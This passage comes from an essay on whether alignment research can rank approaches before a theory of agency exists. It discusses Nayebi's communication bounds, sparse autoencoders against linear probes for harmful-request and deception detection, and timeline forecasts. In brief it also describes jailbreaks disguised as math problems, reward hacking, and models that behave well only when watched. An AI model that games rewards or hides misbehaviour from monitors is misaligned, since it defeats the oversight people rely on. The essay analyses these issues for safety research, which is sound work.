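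Carnot didn't think he had a complete theory. He said people would have one only when they could predict every effect of heat acting in a given way on any body. He also believed, wrongly, that heat passes through an engine without being used up. This led him to estimate that a kilogram of coal could raise 3,920 cubic metres of water by a metre, more than the energy in the coal would allow. But he was right that the best engines, which raised 195, were far below the limit.

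In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the same false belief about heat that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated. The average engine in that year's reports had a duty of 48.7 million. According to Nuvolari, doubts like Palmer's were one reason the rest of Britain was slow to accept the Cornish results. Anyone who had waited for a theory before ranking the engines, and then trusted the one most people held, would have ranked them worse than someone who only read the reports.

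Steam engines were easy to rank because duty was very close to what the mine owners wanted, which was to spend less on coal, and because an engine can't tell when somebody is measuring it. Researchers who test today's models to learn about later ones have neither advantage. So the history of steam is good evidence that ranking doesn't always require a theory, but it doesn't address Kosoy's worry about systems that behave well because people are watching.

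### Putting theory first is also a ranking

Wentworth put work on understanding agency ahead of everything else without having the theory he is looking for. He also ranks theoretical questions, and in *The Plan* he puts abstraction (how minds represent high-level things such as trees and cars) first because so many of his other questions depend on it.

Kosoy makes similar comparisons. She is pessimistic about creating more intelligent humans and leaving alignment to them, partly because she thinks it would be harder to make adults much more intelligent than to align an AI. She has a plan for aligning an AI but isn't sure that anybody has a serious plan for making adults much more intelligent. People ordinarily rank research for reasons like these, which don't depend on any theorem about agents.

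People can avoid contradicting themselves by saying that "theory first" is only about the order of work. But theory should come first only if it is likely to be finished with enough time left to use it.

For example, suppose only one of two approaches can work, nobody knows which, and researchers have ten years. Each year of full effort on the right approach adds five percentage points to the chance of success. If they split their effort evenly, the right approach gets the equivalent of five years, and their chance is 25%.

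Alternatively, they could spend the first three years on a theory that would identify the right approach. If they find the theory, seven years of full effort give them a 35% chance. If they don't, they split the seven years and have a 17.5% chance. Starting with the theory is better only if they are more than 43% likely to find it in time. If the search took one year, a chance of 11% would be enough. If it took five, even being certain to find the theory would only bring them back to 25%.

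The example leaves out any other benefits of the theory, and real approaches don't divide so neatly into right and wrong. But it shows that people who put theory first for this reason need to forecast how likely the theory is to arrive and how long it will take. That forecast is a judgement about how promising a line of research is, so they can't say that all such judgements have to wait. They can fairly say that this one is easier than comparing interpretability with training on human feedback, because it doesn't require measuring an AI's alignment.

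### What an unfinished theory can compare

In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail, a research group led by Altair, describes several ways mathematics about agents might help. The most demanding is direct calculation. Newton, for example, could calculate the path of a cannonball, and engineers could use the numbers directly. Dovetail doesn't expect agent foundations to work like this.

A theory can also provide a proof of concept. Einstein's E = mc² suggested that matter contains enormous energy long before anyone knew how to release much of it. A mathematical description of a corrigible agent would likewise give engineers a strong reason to try to build one, and would move corrigibility up the ranking.

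Proving that an approach is impractical would lower its rank. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and a forecast is useless once its errors have grown a hundredfold, it stays useful for about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add only another week, so they would not be worth funding as a way to forecast next year's weather. Dovetail would like a similar result about an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong version of human values. Many people's views about AI risk depend heavily on how bad the future would probably be under such an agent, and nobody has a theorem about it.

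Dovetail mostly expects to produce qualitative results, which describe how a system behaves without giving exact numbers. Programmers, for example, choose a method that takes n² steps over one that takes n³, and seldom calculate the exact time of either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, policymakers could similarly use network theory to see that limiting how many people anyone could meet would slow the spread of the virus, even if they didn't get the limit exactly right. In alignment, researchers might prove that a certain way of training has some chance of producing a corrigible agent, and later work out how large that chance is. Of these kinds of help, only direct calculation requires anything like a finished theory.

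#### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

Nayebi's theory in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) already gives reason to prefer some approaches over others. It treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. For example, the traveller and her assistant might each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how good it would be to take a taxi at four in the morning. They exchange messages and revise their estimates until the two numbers are very likely to be within a small distance ε of each other. In general, N parties, some human and some AI, must all agree on each of M objectives.

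Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Going from 5 objectives to 500 multiplies this bound by 100, and doubling the number of parties multiplies it by four. Greater precision is cheap by comparison, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound.

He has a stronger bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit changes the parties' beliefs by a limited amount and the parties must first reconcile their starting beliefs. It replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of situations that can arise and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. With a million situations and ν = 0.1, the first term is 100,000 and the second is usually less than 10, so the number of situations matters far more than the precision.

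Parties with limited computing power can do much worse. In one of Nayebi's cases, two parties disagree only about something extremely rare, and the methods he considers need on the order of e^D samples before the first message, where D is the number of situations. For 30 situations, that is about ten trillion samples. He concludes that some reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people want, is inevitable in large settings.

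Nayebi concludes from these results that people should try to agree on a short list of values instead of encoding all of them, and should concentrate testing on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading it evenly. This counts in favour of corrigibility and against the kind of value learning Wentworth hopes for, which would cover human values as a whole. In separate work, Nayebi proposes a small set of values for a corrigible agent.

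How far the ranking can be trusted depends on the assumptions behind it. Nayebi gives his ideal agents unlimited computing power, perfect communication and no wish to mislead, and argues that the problem can only be harder for real agents. That is true if real agents face the same problem. His bounds show that hard cases exist, but they don't show that human values are one of them. If the 500 objectives are closely related, agreement on a few might settle most of the others, and Nayebi recommends looking for ways to compress them. His conclusion about reward hacking also goes further than his proof, which constructs a bad case but doesn't show that every large setting is bad.

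The definition of alignment is an even bigger assumption. An AI could agree with the traveller about how good every journey would be and still not care. So the bounds can show that one approach needs more communication than another, but they can't show which is more likely to produce an AI that acts on what it has learned.

Nayebi also compares several earlier frameworks by whether they have ten useful features, such as coping with noisy messages. The frameworks include debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to train more capable ones. Amplification has every feature that debate has, and also allows approximate agreement. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI helps a person whose goal only the person knows, also allows approximate agreement, but unlike debate it requires the parties to start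 from the same beliefs, so neither ranks above the other on this list. This partial order doesn't require a theory of agency, but it ranks frameworks by how general their mathematics is, not by how likely they are to succeed.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, experiments led Google DeepMind to lower the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a major line of interpretability work. An SAE rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could recognize. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a practical task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive AI, SAEs should already make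 something possible that simpler tools didn't.

They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Their rival tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each part of the network's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request but only asks the model to repeat it in capital letters.

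The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

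The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the network's activity instead of the activity itself. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, because the SAEs lost some of the information the detector needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups of prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They fixed this before the final test, so SAEs had helped improve the data on which the linear probe won. The team thought they could probably have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

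They wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at several tasks for which SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss, which measures how badly an SAE rebuilds the original activity, may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Newer SAEs had improved on this measure, but detectors built from SAEs still didn't consistently beat simpler ones.

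This looks like a small-scale version of Wentworth's glider problem, since researchers had been improving a metric without getting closer to their goal. But they discovered this by choosing a better test, without a theory of agents. A theory might still have helped them interpret the result. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task, and they said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They kept SAEs as a tool and explored other research.

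Linear probes will probably still be better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests in somewhat stronger models, because people can keep collecting labelled examples and training new probes. This ranking is less likely to hold for detecting a model's own hidden plans. Probes also did better than SAEs at detecting deception in tests by Apollo Research, but a probe has to be trained on examples of what it is meant to detect. Anthropic sees a substantial risk that monitors trained on artificial examples will miss real cases. SAEs don't need labelled examples, so they might be more useful for finding a kind of plan that nobody has thought to look for.

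### Comparisons of training methods in 2026

The difficulty of a test often determines whether researchers can use it to rank two training methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with models that had been through character training, which teaches a model a set of values and traits. None of the models gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request, so that test couldn't rank them. When the researchers disguised 313 such requests as mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8.1% and each character-trained model to at most 1.4%. This is good evidence that character training helps a small model resist one kind of disguise, but weak evidence about a much stronger model, which might recognize the disguised requests as harmful without character training, or behave well only because it recognizes the test.

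The choice of data can affect a ranking as much as the choice of test. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) introduces a method of learning from people's preferences and compares it with two others. On one dataset, the new method was significantly better for two of the models. On another, where every prompt came with both a good and a bad answer, all three methods did about equally well, so that dataset alone would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

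A ranking can also change when situations become less familiar. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and trained versions of it on sets of principles from different ethical perspectives. The perspectives could rank significantly differently on less familiar harms than on harms like those in the training data. This supports Wentworth and Kosoy without appealing to superintelligence, since a stronger system will face situations less familiar than any in these tests. Researchers can partly allow for this by giving more weight to rankings that stay the same as the tests become less familiar.

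*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) passes that check better than most. It compares two ways of stopping bad behaviour from spreading when training accidentally rewards it. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to behave badly during training, so that it learns to connect the bad behaviour with those instructions and behaves normally without them. Inoculation midtraining tries to create a similar boundary by training the model on a special collection of documents before the rewards begin.

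The researchers then rewarded models for giving risky advice. Without any protection, almost all the models' answers became misaligned, on that task and on unrelated questions. With midtraining on a broad collection of documents about unsafe behaviour, misalignment stayed close to zero on both in every run when the instructions didn't call for bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run, as did midtraining on each of the other collections.

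A few successful runs don't prove that a method is reliable. A method that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 24% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But the experiment also gives a clue about why midtraining works. Document collections about unrelated subjects, such as baking and the Golden Gate Bridge, gave poor protection, so the content of the documents matters and not just the extra training.

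That makes the order more likely to hold for somewhat stronger models trained in the same way. It's much less clear that either method would protect a system far more capable than its makers. In the experiment, the researchers chose which bad behaviour to reward and could prepare the model for it. With a more capable system, they would have to guess which bad behaviours their training might reward by mistake, including some they couldn't recognize.

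## Whether to wait for the theory when time is short

Rankings based on tests of today's models may not hold for far more capable ones, so a theory that made rankings more reliable could be worth some delay. How much delay depends on how much time there is and how likely researchers are to finish the theory.

### Kosoy's two plans

Kosoy uses the word "metastrategy" for a way of reaching a technical solution in time. Her favourite is the conservative metastrategy, which starts by stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible. Researchers then develop the theory of agents until they can propose adequate alignment methods with high confidence. Ideally, results that would help someone build more powerful AI come last. Researchers test the theory with experiments that would do little harm if it were wrong. They return to the theory if a test goes badly and try something more ambitious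 if it goes well. They continue until they can deploy an AI that defends people against dangerous ones.

In the incrementalist metastrategy, developers first find an advance in AI capability, possibly by trial and error. They then look for a way to align the new design, preferably one that will also work on later designs, and check the result with experiments and interpretability tools. If the check fails, they try another way. Once it succeeds, they deploy a defence system if the AI is good enough for that, then look for the next advance.

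People test and correct their work under both plans, but under the incrementalist plan a capable system exists before anybody knows how to align it. Two of Kosoy's three main objections follow from this.

One problem is that advances leak. Unless developers keep each advance secret until they have aligned it, or governments stop others from using it, less careful developers will build on it. Kosoy says even safety-conscious companies share many technical details, and their employees move to other organizations. Non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce because a company may never find out someone broke one. She compares the plan to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Theorems can leak too, but turning a theorem into a dangerous system usually takes more work.

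Kosoy also expects progress to be unpredictable. A new design might make the existing alignment methods useless, and developers could spend a long time looking for new ones while news of the design spread. If careless competitors improved on it, the careful developers would have to catch up with systems that nobody could align. She admitted in 2023 that there had been few large, unexpected innovations in the few years since companies adopted the plan, so this objection was mostly a forecast.

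Her remaining objection is that nobody can reliably measure alignment, so developers can't complete the checking step. She thinks the companies don't really try to complete it. Their products had known faults, such as jailbreaks and made-up facts, that they could patch but not fix in general, but they kept adding capabilities. Under the plan, a failed check should have sent them back to work on alignment.

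But nobody is following the first step of the conservative plan either. Kosoy says the main way her plan can fail is that somebody else builds a dangerous AI first. She argues it works better than the incrementalist plan when others ignore it, because theorists aren't adding much to the danger. That is true, but it won't help if others build a dangerous AI first. She also says a competent civilization would choose her plan, but accepts that this doesn't prove it is best for ours.

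One reader objected that Kosoy had combined two separate ideas, taking longer and relying on mathematics. The reader said people could spend the extra time on machine learning experiments or psychology, and saw only intuitions in favour of mathematics. Another reader asked whether the lack of rigorous proofs in those fields shows that proofs are unnecessary, or that the fields aren't mature enough to produce safe AI. The first reader agreed that the habits of other fields don't settle the matter. A third reader wanted Kosoy to criticize her own plan as thoroughly as she had criticized the others.

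The first reader seems right about most of Kosoy's case. Leaks and unpredictable progress are reasons not to build a system before we know how to align it, whether that knowledge comes from theorems or experiments. Only the measurement objection supports theory in particular.

### How finished Kosoy needs the theory to be

The conservative plan requires less than a complete theory. In 2025 Kosoy set a similar threshold for comparing approaches, writing that people need to complete the theory of agents before they can have strong confidence about which are more promising. None of the other researchers has come as close to the strong form of the claim.

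Her view is still the middle form, that people can rank approaches without the theory but not with strong confidence, because she ranked some in the same comment. Her best guess for creating an aligned AI was her own proposal, Physicalist Superimitation. She was less optimistic about Quantilized Debate, and she didn't usually think of safer language-model agents as a viable route at all.

When someone doubted that anybody could complete such a theory, especially soon, Kosoy explained that by "complete" she meant that the theory exists and engineers can use it, as with information theory. She wanted it to be at least as finished as complexity theory. She added that she probably should have said "create" instead of "complete".

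### An invented example

Suppose that only one of two approaches, A and B, can work, and that present evidence makes it 60% likely to be A (an invented figure). If people back A now, their chance of success is 60% of what it would be if they knew the right approach today.

A complete theory would show for certain which approach is right. It arrives in time with probability q, but by then only a share r of the original chance of success remains, because there is less time to do the work. Waiting therefore keeps q × r of the original chance, and is better than backing A now only if q × r is more than 0.6. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, q × r is 0.45, so backing A now is better.

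Waiting for a partial theory can make more sense than waiting for a complete one. Suppose a partial theory is sure to arrive and would make people 75% likely to choose the right approach, but waiting for it leaves 0.9 of the original chance of success. Waiting then gives them 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is better than starting now.

People could also set a time limit on the search for the complete theory. Suppose they search until 0.9 of the chance remains, and then back A if they haven't found the theory. Half the time they find it and have 0.9, and otherwise they have 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The average is 0.72, the best result so far, although the theory is no more likely to arrive than before. So most of the loss from waiting came from refusing to act without the theory.

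In *The Plan*, Wentworth says he would work on basic confusions about agency until powerful AI was 18 to 24 months away, and then "slap something together" using whatever he had understood by then. He expected this last step to take less than a year and added a margin for delays. The plan depends on his recognizing when AI was that close, which would be difficult.

Backing A now is worth nothing, however, if no approach can succeed without the complete theory. Kosoy argues that an AI nobody understands will be either too weak or misaligned, and someone might conclude from this that every approach needs the complete theory.

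| Choice | If A or B can work without the complete theory | If neither can |
|---|---|---|
| Back A now | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wait for the complete theory, however long it takes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Get the partial theory, then choose | 0.675 | 0 |
| Search for the complete theory for a limited time, then back A | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Someone who isn't sure which column is right can weight the two by how likely each is. If the complete theory has more than a 25% chance of being necessary, even waiting without a limit is better than backing A now. So people who agree about how promising A and B are, and about when the theory will arrive, can still disagree about whether to wait.

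The limited search does at least as well as unlimited waiting in both columns, but it has to be fairly quick. If it used up 30% of the chance instead of 10%, it would be worth only 0.56 in the first column, less than backing A now.

### Wentworth's forecasts

Nobody can measure q or r for the real problem, but Wentworth has published dated forecasts and reviewed them most years. In December 2021 he thought his plan had a better than even chance of working in time. He thought powerful AI was probably 10 to 15 years away and expected the field to have a workable paradigm in about five.

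A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he thought this was on schedule. He said he had privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for getting the theory to work in practice. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but that "basically didn't happen". He noted that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, though he wasn't very worried yet.

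By December 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes three or four months that he and Lorell spent trying to build an image editor based on natural latents. It was meant to let users make changes that feel natural to people, such as moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and he called the project a major mistake because they learned so little from it. He was still pleased with how much two people had achieved, but estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track.

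At the end of 2025, Wentworth was looking for the next foothold after natural latents and described the search as "wide open". He had expected the core concepts to take three years, but they were unfinished after four. In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one reader thought he and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and later said the number might be closer to 1,000.

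The five years end this month without the paradigm he expected. This is only one researcher's forecast, and he says the results were better than he would have expected in 2020 from two people. But he was in a good position to know how the work was going, and he was still too optimistic. Anyone who now expects a usable theory within five years should explain why they expect faster progress than in the last five.

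### How much time there is

Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that dangerous AI was probably still multiple decades away, and that expecting human-level AI within ten years was "a little extreme". In 2025 she thought people more likely than not had over 15 years. It is too early to score her forecast, but the evidence since then points toward less time.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth expected AI that improves itself to arrive in two or three years if the new reasoning models could lead to it. He thought it more likely that they couldn't. In that case, he expected it to take about ten years, and he expected investment and interest in AI to collapse within the next year or so, which has not happened.

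Other forecasters have also moved toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An AI counts as an automated coder when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Such a system could speed up research on more dangerous systems without being especially dangerous itself. But according to *Monday AI Radar 18*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 80% range for human-level AI runs from 3 years to 100.

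With a range that wide, people have to decide how much weight to give the short scenarios. Kosoy doubts that any method could do much about the risk in two years. If she is right, people should plan mainly for the longer scenarios, where their choices matter. Someone who thinks two years of work on current models could make a real difference should give the short scenarios more weight.

### MIRI's change of strategy

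MIRI, which did more than any other organization to start this research, no longer expects to finish it in time. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI began to focus on agent foundations in 2013, moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020, and made policy and communications its top priority in January 2024. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) judged that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

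MIRI changed course because time was short, which doesn't show that the theory was unnecessary or that MIRI's earlier work was a mistake. During its 2025 fundraiser, one employee, giving a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

A suspension would also resemble the first step of Kosoy's conservative plan. She thinks a policy that delays dangerous AI only provides more time, which she would use to work on theory. In the invented example, a suspension that raised q to 0.8 and r to 0.95 would make even unlimited waiting worth 0.76, more than backing A now. So MIRI's campaign and Kosoy's research could each make the other more useful.

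### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

In 2023 David Manheim responded to Yudkowsky's view that too little time remained for agent foundations to have much effect. He thought this conclusion was premature at best, partly because policy might provide more time and partly because short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed.

Manheim also argued that mathematical work could help with current methods. Many machine learning safety projects investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. And if oversight and policy controlled the first human-level AIs for a decade or two, people would still need a way to align much more capable ones, and theorists could spend that time looking for one.

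His most useful point for the choice between waiting and acting is that society can pay for both mathematical theory and work on the safety of language models. The language model work wasn't badly short of funds, and people who are good at mathematical research aren't always as good at machine learning, so moving every theorist to experiments would gain less than it seems. The invented example leaves this out because everyone in it has to make the same choice.

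Manheim didn't recommend waiting. He said agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to cut back work that is critical to the coming decade. He also described mathematical research as among the safety work least likely to speed up AI. A commenter was less sure of this, and had avoided publishing several ideas about agents for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable systems.

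### Whether AI mathematicians change the calculation

In 2026, AI systems have proved many theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If they could do the same for agent foundations, the theory might be ready much sooner than Wentworth's experience suggests.

Some open questions about agents are precise enough for an AI to attempt, and a computer could check the proofs. Appel and Kosoy left such questions open about efficient algorithms, and Wyeth and Hutter left others open about AIXI in random environments. OpenAI's 2026 results on the Fourier transform answered similarly precise questions, because mathematicians had long agreed on what a circuit is and how to measure its size.

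Many of Wentworth's questions aren't in that form yet. He wants to know, for instance, whether a bacterium has a utility function and what kind of mathematical object human values are. *The Plan − 2025 Update* uses a gas in a box to illustrate the kind of answer he wants. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion. After a short time, even a superintelligence could predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

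Mathematicians can try to prove this because physicists have already identified the three quantities. Wentworth wants a general account of which quantities matter in all systems, including those with trees or people. An AI can't prove a theorem about that until someone, human or AI, proposes a definition.

First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, tested only the part of research that comes after the question is clear. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level problems. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) notes the organizers' caveat that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

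Definitions are also harder to check than proofs. Suppose somebody defines a corrigible assistant as one that never stops the traveller from pressing the cancel button. An AI could prove that a design meets this definition, and a computer could confirm every step. But an assistant that lets her press the button and then ignores it also meets the definition, so the proof wouldn't guarantee that the button works.

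So far, researchers report that AI helps more with technical work than with new concepts. In a discussion that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one of Lorell's collaborators said that Lorell tried to use a language model for something at least once a day. The models were good at finding known results and writing code, and could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless". Later replies said that newer models were definitely better at what the earlier ones could do, but that it was still unclear whether they could help with new theory.

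The mathematician Aaron Pixton had a similar experience in his own field. In August, he wrote in *LLMs in Math 2026* (Pixton, 2026) that some of his interactions with AI had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics this year, but that the effect was still relatively small. He wrote this before OpenAI's results of October and November, so his assessment may already be out of date.

By October, AI had also helped with theoretical work on agents. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project Ngo supervised, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game and defines new kinds of equilibrium to describe people who get stuck in bad arrangements with their future selves. The mathematics was done with "substantial AI assistance", which is at least a sign that AI can help with a theory whose definitions are still changing.

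Using AI to speed up the mathematics doesn't necessarily make waiting a better choice, because AI can also speed up work on capabilities. When a reader asked Manheim about this, he said he didn't expect AI to help mathematical safety research more than it helped capabilities, and so expected a net loss. In the invented example, suppose AI raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers r from 0.9 to 0.7. Waiting without a limit improves from 0.45 to 0.56, which is still worse than backing A now. The limited search falls from 0.72 to about 0.64.

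An unfinished theory might still be useful to the AI systems that take over the research. In the discussion where Kosoy set her threshold, one participant argued that even agendas with no hope of practical use for decades are worth developing now, because people could later ask AI to continue them. Without them, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Demski thought this made less sense for research meant to give companies a safer kind of AI to switch to, because a nearly finished alternative is very different from a few ideas an AI could elaborate.

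Wentworth also expects to hand some of the work to AI if time is short, but he thinks progress would then depend mostly on how much people understand, because they would have to tell real advances from what he calls "slop". A proof checker would help them reject bad proofs, but they would need to understand agency fairly well to recognize a bad definition.
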